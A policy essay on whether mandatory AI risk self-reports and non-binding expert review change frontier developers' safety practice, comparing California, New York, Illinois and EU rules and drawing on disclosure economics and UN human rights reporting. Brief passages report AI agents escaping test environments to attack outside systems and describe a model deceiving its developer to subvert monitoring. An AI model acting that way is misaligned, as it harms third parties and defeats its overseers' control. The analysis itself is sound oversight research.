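# Do Mandatory Self-Reports and Non-Binding Expert Review Change AI Developers' Safety Practice?

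## What AI developers must report and who reviews it

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring companies that train the most capable AI models to report the dangers those models pose and the precautions the companies take. The companies decide much of what these reports contain. Over the same period, independent experts have begun to review developers' risk reports and publish criticism, which the developers can accept or ignore. It is not obvious that either practice, or the two together, changes how developers behave. Both practices have precedents outside AI. States have reported on themselves to United Nations human rights committees for decades, and the committees' replies are also non-binding.

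In a *self-report*, a company or state describes its own conduct or risks to an outside body. The *review body* is the agency or the group of independent experts that reads the self-report and responds to it. The response is *non-binding feedback* if the company or state may lawfully ignore its findings and recommendations.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that can answer advanced biology questions. In February it submits a *risk report*, a periodic assessment of the severe risks its models pose and of its safeguards. In the report, the developer concludes that the model gives little help to anyone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, because the developer's testers could not get useful instructions from it. Five outside scientists read the full report and question the staff. They learn that the testers had three days and that none was a biologist. In April the scientists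 reply that the conclusion may well be right but the evidence for it is thin, and they advise the developer to repeat the test with specialists over several weeks. The developer does not have to follow this advice. Its next risk report is due in August, and the scientists then check what the developer did about their advice. This round of report, review, feedback and follow-up is one *reporting cycle*.

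By August, three things may have changed. The company may disclose in its new document how short the test was, which is a *report change*. It may have hired the biologists, run the long test and, after a bad result, put a filter on certain questions, which is a *practice change*. And fewer people may get help with a weapon than otherwise would have, which is a *harm change*. Each change can happen without the next. A company can disclose that its test lasted three days and never run a longer one, or it can add a filter that outsiders get round in an afternoon, which changes its practice but doesn't reduce harm. Researchers therefore can't conclude from better documents alone that companies are safer.

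### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It has applied since 1 January 2026, a year before the laws in New York and Illinois, according to a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Act defines a *frontier developer* as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

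*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, lists those duties. A large developer must publish and comply with a *safety framework*, its policy on how it will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

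The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may choose not to involve any. The developer may redact public versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

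Other disclosures go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing, a large developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. Developers use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them, so some dangers could arise before release. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

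The summaries of internal-use risk are the closest match to the self-report in the example, because developers must periodically send them to an outside reader. The Office must set up a channel for the summaries and restrict access to staff who need to know, but its duty to review covers only incident reports. From January 2027, it must also send the Governor and the Legislature a yearly anonymized, aggregated account of those incidents. The committee lists no duty for the Office to question a developer about a summary, respond to it, or show it to independent experts.

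The Attorney General enforces the Act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation; an earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. For the smallest company in the large-developer class, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk (unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith), or departs from its own framework. The duty to follow its own framework may matter more than it seems. If the framework promises regular risk reports with outside review, then on a plain reading that voluntary practice becomes a legal obligation, at least until the developer publishes an amended framework and explains the change.

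### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, required outside evaluation of models, but legislators removed the requirement amid industry opposition, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine state, European and voluntary schemes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it close to California's Act. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, large developers will send confidential quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. BillTrack50,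 a legislation tracker, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's regulator will also have broad power to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services can write rules only to recognise certain federal standards. The New York office might use its power to set up regular questions and replies about the quarterly summaries, but neither tracker mentions a duty to do so.

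Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Much of the act follows California's SB 53, and the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a framework in the same words. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large developers must send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency and report incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. CSIS gives the incident-reporting deadline as 15 days, but its analysis stops in June, before the Governor signed the bill.

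Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) interprets the framework and audit duties as starting on 1 January 2028. The rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

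The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, can also designate smaller models. CSIS counts four duties for providers of these models: evaluating them, assessing and reducing their risks, reporting incidents, and keeping them secure. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail. Its signatories agree to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The Code also sets more finely graded deadlines for reporting incidents than any American law, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

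A developer that signs the Code must have outside evaluators test its model unless the model is similar to one that already counts as safe enough or the developer cannot find adequate experts. The developer draws on the evaluators' results for its self-report, but the evaluators do not review the finished report.

| Regime | Is the report compulsory? | How often is it due? | Who reads it? | Must the reader respond? | Can anyone enforce the response? |
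|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes | Framework: yearly review. Transparency report: each new model. Internal-use summary: every three months or another reasonable schedule | The public; for the summaries, the Office of Emergency Services | No. The Office must review incident reports only | There is no response to enforce. The Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of the Act |
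| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Internal-use summary: quarterly | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No known duty, though the office can write rules | There is no response to enforce. The state can penalise breaches of the Act |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act (from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028) | Yes | Internal-use summary: regularly. Audit: yearly | The emergency management agency, the Attorney General and, from 2028, an independent auditor | The auditor must write a report, with any recommendations | No known duty to adopt recommendations. The Attorney General can penalise breaches of the Act |
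| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act's duties, yes. The Code's documents, for signatories | Framework: regular review. Model report: each new model | The AI Office | No known duty | The Commission can enforce the Act's duties |

### Compulsory reports without expert feedback

As of December 2026, no regime in operation requires both that AI developers submit periodic self-reports and that independent experts reply to them. In California, developers must submit the reports, but the recipient does not have to reply. Independent experts have written detailed replies to some developers' risk reports, but only by agreement with the developers.

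In 2028, Illinois will come closest to combining mandatory reporting with non-binding expert review, through a compulsory yearly audit by an independent auditor. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, also surveys other states and lists what an Illinois audit report must contain. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods and the information it relied on. The report must also include any recommendations for improving the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", but none of the listed requirements obliges the developer to accept or respond to them.

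But the audits give feedback on a narrower question than the one the scientists in the example addressed. A compliance auditor asks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. If the framework promised a three-day test by generalists, the company complies by running one. An auditor could do the job without asking whether three days of testing can support the conclusion, because that question concerns the quality of the risk assessment. Much will depend on how auditors interpret their brief, and law firms already differ on what the audit covers. Latham & Watkins describes a compliance audit, while Crowell & Moring describes an audit of model risks and mitigations.

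Two proposals from June 2026 would close more of the gap. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require licensed verifiers to assess each large developer's compliance and the adequacy of its framework and risk mitigation twice a year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework for legislation, and the committee reproduces its main terms. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and be able to question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's information, analytical rigour and redactions, stating whether it disagreed with any key claim, especially about the overall level of risk. Apart from confidential material, the developer could restrict little of what the evaluator published. Anthropic's framework, which no legislature has enacted, is almost exactly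 the imagined cycle of reporting and review, with the reporting required by law.

### The case for "trust but verify", and the case against

California's lawmakers left out the expert reply partly on purpose. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and he commissioned a group of experts to recommend an alternative. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) outlined an approach that supporters call "trust but verify", and SB 53 put a version of it into law.

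*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI moves so quickly that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, while a late one leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because developers hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management, but it requires them to disclose the basis for it and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, also defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

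If SB 53 is meant to inform later policy, it could succeed without changing any developer's conduct in its first years, as long as legislators learned enough from the disclosures to write better rules. But the information has to reach them, and the summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from California's public records law and few officials may see them. An earlier draft of the bill would have made the underlying assessments public.

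The "verify" half is also weak. The committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and observed that it sets no particular standard for what developers disclose. Drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the bill once required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2030, and the auditor to send a summary to the Attorney General within 30 days. Amendments removed that clause and most of the maximum penalty. The remaining checks are the review of incident reports, the ban on false statements and protection for whistleblowers. These can expose lies and accidents, but they are much less likely to expose bad reasoning done in good faith, which expert reviewers are best placed to find.

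In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, exposing another weakness. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported complaints that SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident is too high to cover such cases, because it requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. One category in the committee's list does not require such harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into someone else's website without hurting anyone could still fall outside every category.

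Some of the strongest criticism of relying on disclosure alone has come from people the law regulates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that "it is time to go beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued that qualified third parties should test them and that the authorities should be able to block or reverse a release that fails. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the European Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has objected to letting companies "grade their own homework". Singer and colleagues, in defending SB 53, do not treat it as final either. They want California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The two camps disagree mostly about how much a developer will do because others can see its work, and how much it will do only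 under compulsion.

### California's moves towards outside verification

The industry's main argument against compulsory audits was that there were hardly any auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked common procedures, professional rules and enough resources. In July 2026, the privacy committee reviewed a series of failed audit clauses and accepted this as a fair description of the obstacle. Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 are meant to create the profession before anyone makes audits compulsory.

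Under SB 813, the state designates *independent verification organisations*, auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The statute, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. The company being assessed may pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The incentive to hire one is mild, because if someone later sues over harm from a model, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The July version of the bill went further and would have had a seven-member commission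 write a minimum and an advanced safety standard.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it creates a public registry by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting such audits. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the registry. The legislature softened this law too. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

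Nine days after signing the two bills, with the escaped agents in the news, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend firmer measures and speed up both new laws. Their recommendations, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on 18 November 2026. The Government Operations Agency wrote them in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. According to Random Lengths News, the document proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The verifiers would need a licence and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order an immediate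 halt to a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Developers would have 48 hours, down from 15 days, to report a critical incident.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported a recommendation that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that developers no longer choose and hire their own. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Assignment by the state would relieve some of that pressure, but it would do less about the small size of the field. One writer of the Carnegie study has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the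 Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the study's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts, and its members can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. If the baseline standards also become law, a developer that falls short of them will be in breach even if it disagrees with the verifier. The verifier's advice would then be non-binding only on matters beyond those standards, such as whether a test was long enough or an argument was sound.

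## How reports and unenforced advice could change conduct

A developer that may lawfully ignore its reviewers might still follow their advice because it could lose customers or reputation once people found out it hadn't. Or it may already have wanted a better test but not known how to run one. Economists have mostly studied the threat of loss, while some scholars of international law have paid more attention to confusion and lack of means. Other scholars expect reporting to change very little. All of these theories make testable predictions.

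### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it or stay silent. Both concluded that the seller ends up revealing the truth even if no law requires it, an argument economists call *unravelling*.

Suppose ten AI developers have run the same safety test and received ten different scores, from 1 (the worst) to 10. Customers know that every developer has a score, but they see it only if the developer publishes it, and nobody can publish a false one. If all ten stay silent, customers assume that each has the average score of 5.5. The five developers with scores from 6 to 10 look better if they publish, so they do. Customers then know that the silent developers scored between 1 and 5, so they assume a 3, and the developers with 4 and 5 publish too. The average of the rest drops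 to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, and customers can work out its score.

If markets worked like this, a reporting law would add little. A review body could ask its questions in public, and customers would notice who didn't answer. But the argument holds only if disclosure is truthful and free, and if readers know that the developer has the information and assume the worst when it says nothing. Redactions can break the last condition. A developer that blacks out a page may be hiding a bad result or protecting a trade secret, and a reader who can't tell which has to assume something in between. The theory would also be wrong if developers widely known to have results withheld them year after year and lost no business.

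*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that a manager may withhold even information whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings, such as an earnings forecast, because outsiders are often unsure whether the manager has it. Suppose ten more developers never ran the test, and their models are just as good on average. Customers can't tell an untested developer from one that is hiding a bad score, so the four developers with the lowest scores can now stay silent and pass for untested. The fourteen silent developers average about 4.6, so a developer with a 4 gains from silence and a developer with a 5 gains from publishing. If only one developer had skipped the test, only the two with the lowest scores could hide. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) reaches the same general result, that investors get only partial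 disclosure when they can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or bad news.

Dye's theory implies that developers should withhold test results less often when outsiders know the test took place. If they withheld results just as often in those cases, there would have to be a reason other than that they could plausibly claim to have no results.

### The incentive not to look

In Dye's model, managers receive information by chance. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses whether to test a model, for how long and with which experts, and a duty to report the findings can influence that choice. A developer that tests and finds something bad has to disclose it, while one that doesn't test has nothing to report, and readers will probably assume it is average. A law that requires companies to disclose what they find can therefore discourage them from looking, and their reports may then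 contain little bad news because the companies did little testing.

Something like this may have happened under a 2010 American law that required companies to disclose each year whether certain minerals they used came from mines in the Congo controlled by armed groups. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020) recounts that companies typically reported that they could not determine who controlled the mines. Some probably couldn't, since companies with more dispersed supply chains were less likely to certify their minerals as conflict-free. But some companies then began to trace their suppliers, and auditors learned to certify particular sources. As tracing becomes easier, companies have less excuse for failing to determine who controls the mines.

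Few people would believe a frontier developer that claimed it had never considered whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer could much more easily report that a short test had found nothing. The incentive not to look for dangers is therefore more likely to affect how thoroughly developers test than whether they test, and a researcher who only counted tests would miss this effect. If developers tested at least as thoroughly after a reporting duty began as they did before, including for dangers they expected to find, that would be evidence against the effect.

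### Reporting to an authority that can punish

Readers of a report may be able to do more than take their business elsewhere. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who break a rule and can report themselves to the authority that enforces it. The authority catches a silent offender with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s*. An offender who comes forward pays a sanction *r* for certain. An offender who cares only about the average cost comes forward if

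*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If the authority catches one offender in ten and fines them $10 million, offenders have reason to confess if the fine for confessing is $1 million or less. If the authority sets that fine at exactly $1 million, offenders lose $1 million on average whether or not they confess, so breaking the rule is as tempting as before. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to hunt for people who have confessed, and offenders who dislike risk swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one. In this model, the threat of detection and punishment deters people, and self-reporting makes that threat cheaper to maintain. Behaviour improves only if the authority uses the savings to catch more of those who stay silent, or raises the sanctions.

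In Kaplow and Shavell's model, *s* is zero when there is no penalty, so nobody will report anything that costs them money. Creamer and Simmons point out that domestic self-reporting is usually backed by some power to punish, while international bodies can do very little to states that fail to report. They suggest that peer pressure and officials' discomfort about lying may partly take the place of punishment. If organisations admitted damaging facts as readily to a body that could not punish them as to one that could, Kaplow and Shavell's condition would not determine whether they report.

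A developer's risk report also differs from a confession in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where the authority sets the penalty for a confessed violation and can lower it until violators are better off confessing. A developer whose model could help someone make a pathogen has not necessarily broken a rule, but reporting the danger can lose it customers, delay the release or bring closer scrutiny. An authority has much less control over how customers and rivals react to such a report.

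### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer discovers that its filter for dangerous biology questions fails in several languages. Repairing the filter would cost $3 million, including the cost of a short delay. If outsiders found out that the developer had known about the flaw and done nothing, it would lose $40 million in contracts and legal claims. Admitting the flaw and leaving it in place would cost the same $40 million with certainty, so the developer either repairs the filter or conceals the problem. It repairs the filter if

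cost of the fix < chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Without reviewers, the chance of exposure is 5% and concealment costs $2 million on average, so the developer says nothing about the flaw in its filter. If independent scientists read the full report and question the staff, the chance of exposure rises to 20% and the average cost of concealment to $8 million, so the developer repairs the filter. Repair is less expensive than concealment whenever the chance of exposure is above 7.5%. The scientists have no power over the developer, but they make it more likely that customers and courts will learn of the flaw.

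If the law also penalizes false statements, the developer pays the penalty only if someone exposes the lie. The average cost of concealment is then the chance of exposure times the sum of the penalty and the other losses from exposure.

| Developer's choice | Average cost without review (5% chance of exposure) | Average cost with review (20% chance of exposure) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the filter | $3 million | $3 million |
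| Conceal the flaw, no penalty | $2 million | $8 million |
| Conceal the flaw, $1 million penalty | $2.05 million | $8.2 million |
| Conceal the flaw, $30 million penalty | $3.5 million | $14 million |

Without review, a penalty of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, adds only $50,000 to the average cost of lying. Concealing the flaw still saves the developer money, and would until the penalty passed $20 million. Review works much better than the small penalty here because the repair is cheap. If the developer had to postpone a major release, at a cost of $15 million, it would conceal the flaw even with reviewers present and a $30 million penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $35 million to prevent this.

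This calculation leaves penalties aside and starts before the developer knows about the flaw, when there is an even chance that the filter is faulty. Apart from the cost of finding a flaw, testing would bring a net gain of $300,000, because the engineers would learn things that are useful elsewhere. Without review, the developer expects to conceal any flaw it finds. Concealment would cost $2 million half the time, or $1 million on average, and the $300,000 gain reduces the net cost of testing to $700,000. If the developer skips the test, an outsider may still find the flaw, and the average loss is $1 million, so the developer tests.

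With review, the developer would have to repair any flaw it found, so testing would cost $1.5 million on average, or $1.2 million after subtracting the side benefits. Skipping the test would still cost $1 million, because reviewers can't find the result of a test that nobody ran. Review would therefore lead the developer to stop testing. Reviewers can reverse this by asking whether the testing was adequate as well as whether the report is true. If their criticism of the missing test cost the developer more than $200,000 in business, testing would again be cheaper than skipping it.

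The example assumes that developers weigh costs against benefits, and that the chance of exposure affects which flaws they fix. If they were just as likely to fix expensive flaws when exposure was unlikely, the example would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

### Falling short by mistake or by choice

In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) doubted that calculation explains most of what states do about their treaties. They assume instead that states generally tend to comply. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, arguing that nobody can count how often states keep their promises because nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They adopt the assumption because they find it more useful for improving compliance, and they give reasons for thinking it plausible.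 Governments have limited time and can't keep reassessing whether each rule serves their interests, so they follow rules by default. Within a bureaucracy, an official who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. States also rarely sign treaties that conflict with their interests, and the negotiations help to shape those interests.

If most states want to comply with treaties, most failures to comply must have causes other than defiance. Critics call this the "managerial" view, and *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) summarises its three explanations: the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed beyond the state's control. The proposed remedies are clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about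 what each party is doing. On this view, a developer that tested its model for three days without a biologist may not have known what an adequate test looked like, and a letter from five scientists could be enough to correct the problem.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but doubt that this supports the managerial school's conclusions. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether music budget cuts have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both districts' orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and a state that signs only treaties it can easily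 comply with will have an excellent compliance record.

The important feature of an agreement, in their terms, is its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They show why deep agreements need the threat of punishment with a model of two states that agree to cut their tariffs from 100%. Each would gain by cheating, but the other can respond by raising its own tariffs for a while. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The more a rule demands, the more it takes to make cheating unattractive, and this also applies to the $15 million repair in the worked example.

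AI developers have even more control over what they commit to than states do. A developer writes its own safety framework and can amend it, so a perfect record of compliance may show only that it promised what it was going to do anyway. A review body's *acceptance rate* is the share of its recommendations that recipients adopt in full or in part. This measure is open to similar doubt, because reviewers can raise it by recommending changes that are easy to make.

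To choose between the two views, a researcher would have to estimate an agreement's depth before counting successes. Downs and colleagues propose estimating it by comparing what the agreement requires with the situation when the parties signed it, or with the trend up to that point, but admit that both baselines are crude. The case for enforcement would be seriously weakened if organisations complied with demanding rules as readily as with easy ones when nobody punished non-compliance. If an organisation with plenty of money and staff kept failing after reviewers had explained exactly what they wanted, that would count heavily against the managerial view.

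Large frontier developers have plenty of money, so lack of means is a weaker excuse for them than for a poor state, although money can't buy a testing method that doesn't exist yet. Ambiguity is a better excuse, because a developer could sincerely believe that three days of testing was enough if the law sets no standard. The managerial view is therefore most convincing for AI when the advice clears up a real uncertainty and places little burden on the developer. Downs and colleagues' argument seems stronger to me than the managerial one when the advice would delay a profitable release.

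Even full compliance may not reduce harm. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the international whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Four routes from review to practice

Creamer and Simmons try to explain how the UN's human rights committees could influence states that they have almost no power to punish. A committee of 10 to 23 independent experts reads a state's report, questions its officials in two or three three-hour meetings, and publishes recommendations. Simmons and Creamer (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, had already tested statistically whether reporting under the Convention Against Torture is associated with better practice. In the later article, Creamer and Simmons describe four ways reporting might improve practice, but say they do not test whether each one does.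 Some of these may not apply to companies, which have no voters and sign no treaties.

Creamer and Simmons call one route *elite socialisation*. Officials who write the report, defend it before the experts and deal with the follow-up gradually come to share the experts' standards, partly because they are persuaded and partly because they want approval. This should work best when officials respect the reviewers' expertise, meet them repeatedly and in person, and hear criticism in a tone they can accept. Some governments have complained that the meetings feel more like a court appearance than a conversation. Creamer and Simmons also advise the committees not to award grades, because states might then care more about avoiding low marks than about the argument. As evidence for socialisation, they scored states' reports under four treaties and found that the reports had generally become more candid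 and more responsive to earlier recommendations. But officials can learn what a committee likes to read without changing their minds. If officials who had been through several reviews made the same decisions at home as officials who had never faced one, socialisation would be having little effect.

*Learning and capacity building* does not require officials to change their values. An official may already want to prevent torture but not know which kinds of police training work, and a committee that has read reports from many countries can pass on what others have tried. When Chile appeared before the committee on discrimination against women, for example, one member suggested prosecuting human traffickers under money-laundering laws, as Argentina had begun to do. Preparing a report can also lead a government to collect statistics it never had. In 1990, fewer than one in ten reports to the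 Human Rights Committee contained relevant statistics. That share rose considerably over the following decades, though nobody knows how accurate the figures are.

For this route to work, the people who attend the review must have some say over practice when they get home. Encouragingly, Latin American delegations often include police chiefs, judges and ministry staff as well as diplomats. But a study cited by Creamer and Simmons, based on interviews in three wealthy democracies, found officials generally unwilling to learn much from the process. Like wealthy states, frontier developers can afford their own experts and may think they have little to learn from anyone else's. The reviewers may learn more. Of the 26 current and former committee members who answered a survey, 70% agreed that reading reports had taught them about common failings and good practice.

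*Domestic mobilisation* works through people outside the government. Campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians can use the report and the committee's reply as official material against a government that breaks its promises. Campaigners can also send the committee a *shadow report*, their own account, to supplement or correct the state's. After Ecuador reported to the Committee Against Torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence sent details of ill-treatment in detention that conflicted with the government's account, and the committee took up the discrepancy in its conclusions. Newspapers in Latin America wrote most about these reviews in the year they took place and often criticised the government. Mobilisation depends on publicity, so it would not be the explanation if confidential reviews changed practice as much as public ones.

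Non-binding advice can become binding through *law development*, when a court includes it in a judgment. After 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered reparations that included changes to the criminal code recommended by three UN committees. Creamer and Simmons found that the court often cites material from UN committees, but they accept that citations do not prove that states obey. The court might also have reached the same decisions without the committees. Law development would add little if judges cited committees only for conclusions they could easily have drawn from their own case law.

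Less hopeful scholars worry about *regulatory ritualism*, in which officials follow the procedure but lose sight of its purpose. Reports could arrive on time, answer every question and contain more data each year without making prisoners any safer. Creamer and Simmons reply that journalists and campaigners have kept the process from becoming an empty performance in at least some states, and that officials who think they are performing a ritual may still absorb something from it. Evidence that reports have improved can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect improvement. If torture fell no faster in states that reported often than in similar states that rarely did, ritualism would be the better explanation.

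## Statistical studies of states that report to UN human rights committees

Simmons and Creamer tested whether states that faced more reviews under the Convention Against Torture went on to treat people better than similar states that faced fewer. They estimated a modest improvement with each additional review. This is evidence that the reviews caused the improvement only if the states were otherwise similar, and Simmons and Creamer's own check leaves room for doubt about that. They also traced the committee's recommendations through newspapers and legislatures in Latin America. Its influence is easier to see there, but connecting that influence with a fall in abuses is more difficult.

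### One reporting cycle under the torture convention

A state that joins the Convention Against Torture must send the Committee Against Torture a first report within a year and a new one at least every four years. In each report, the government describes its laws, the allegations of torture it has received and how it responded, and measures such as police training or limits on pretrial detention. Argentina's 2002 report, for example, broke down disciplinary investigations by province and result. Other governments describe prison food and the size of cells.

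Shadow reports come from campaigners and from *national human rights institutions*, official watchdogs that are usually independent of the government. Committee members compare these reports with the government's when they question its officials. The committee then makes non-binding recommendations, which can be blunt. In 2006 it told the United States that its definition of torture was too narrow, because severe mental suffering counts however long it lasts.

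Creamer and Simmons recount that throughout the 1980s a bloc of members coordinated by the Soviet Union prevented the committees from passing judgment on individual states. That changed in the 1990s, and every committee now publishes recommendations for the states it reviews. Committees have also begun to send a government questions before it writes a report, and its answers count as the report.

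### Comparing states with many reviews and few

Simmons and Creamer collected the reporting histories of 154 parties to the convention from 1988 to 2014. Only 53 had completed three or more cycles. They measured results with a *protection score*, which the political scientist Christopher Fariss developed to rate how well each government protects people from abuses such as torture, killings and disappearances. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and 1 is one standard deviation better.

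On a simple comparison of averages, all the parties improved, and those with three or more reviews improved most. States that never reported started with better scores than those that did, but the reporting states overtook them. This counts against the most obvious *selection effect*, a difference that arises because states that report, or report often, already differed from the others. If only well-behaved governments reported, they should have started ahead. But the groups also differed in ways other than reporting. States with low scores have more room to improve, and a state must have belonged to the convention for years before it can complete three cycles.

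Researchers usually deal with such differences by comparing states that are alike in other respects, but past reviews make this difficult. Suppose a government has a national human rights institution. It is more likely to report, because it has staff who know how, and it may also torture fewer people, because somebody inspects the prisons. A researcher who ignores the institution will attribute its effect to the review. But an earlier review may have led the government to set up the institution, and comparing only states that have one would remove that review's benefit from the results. An ordinary regression gives a wrong answer whether it includes the institution or leaves it out.

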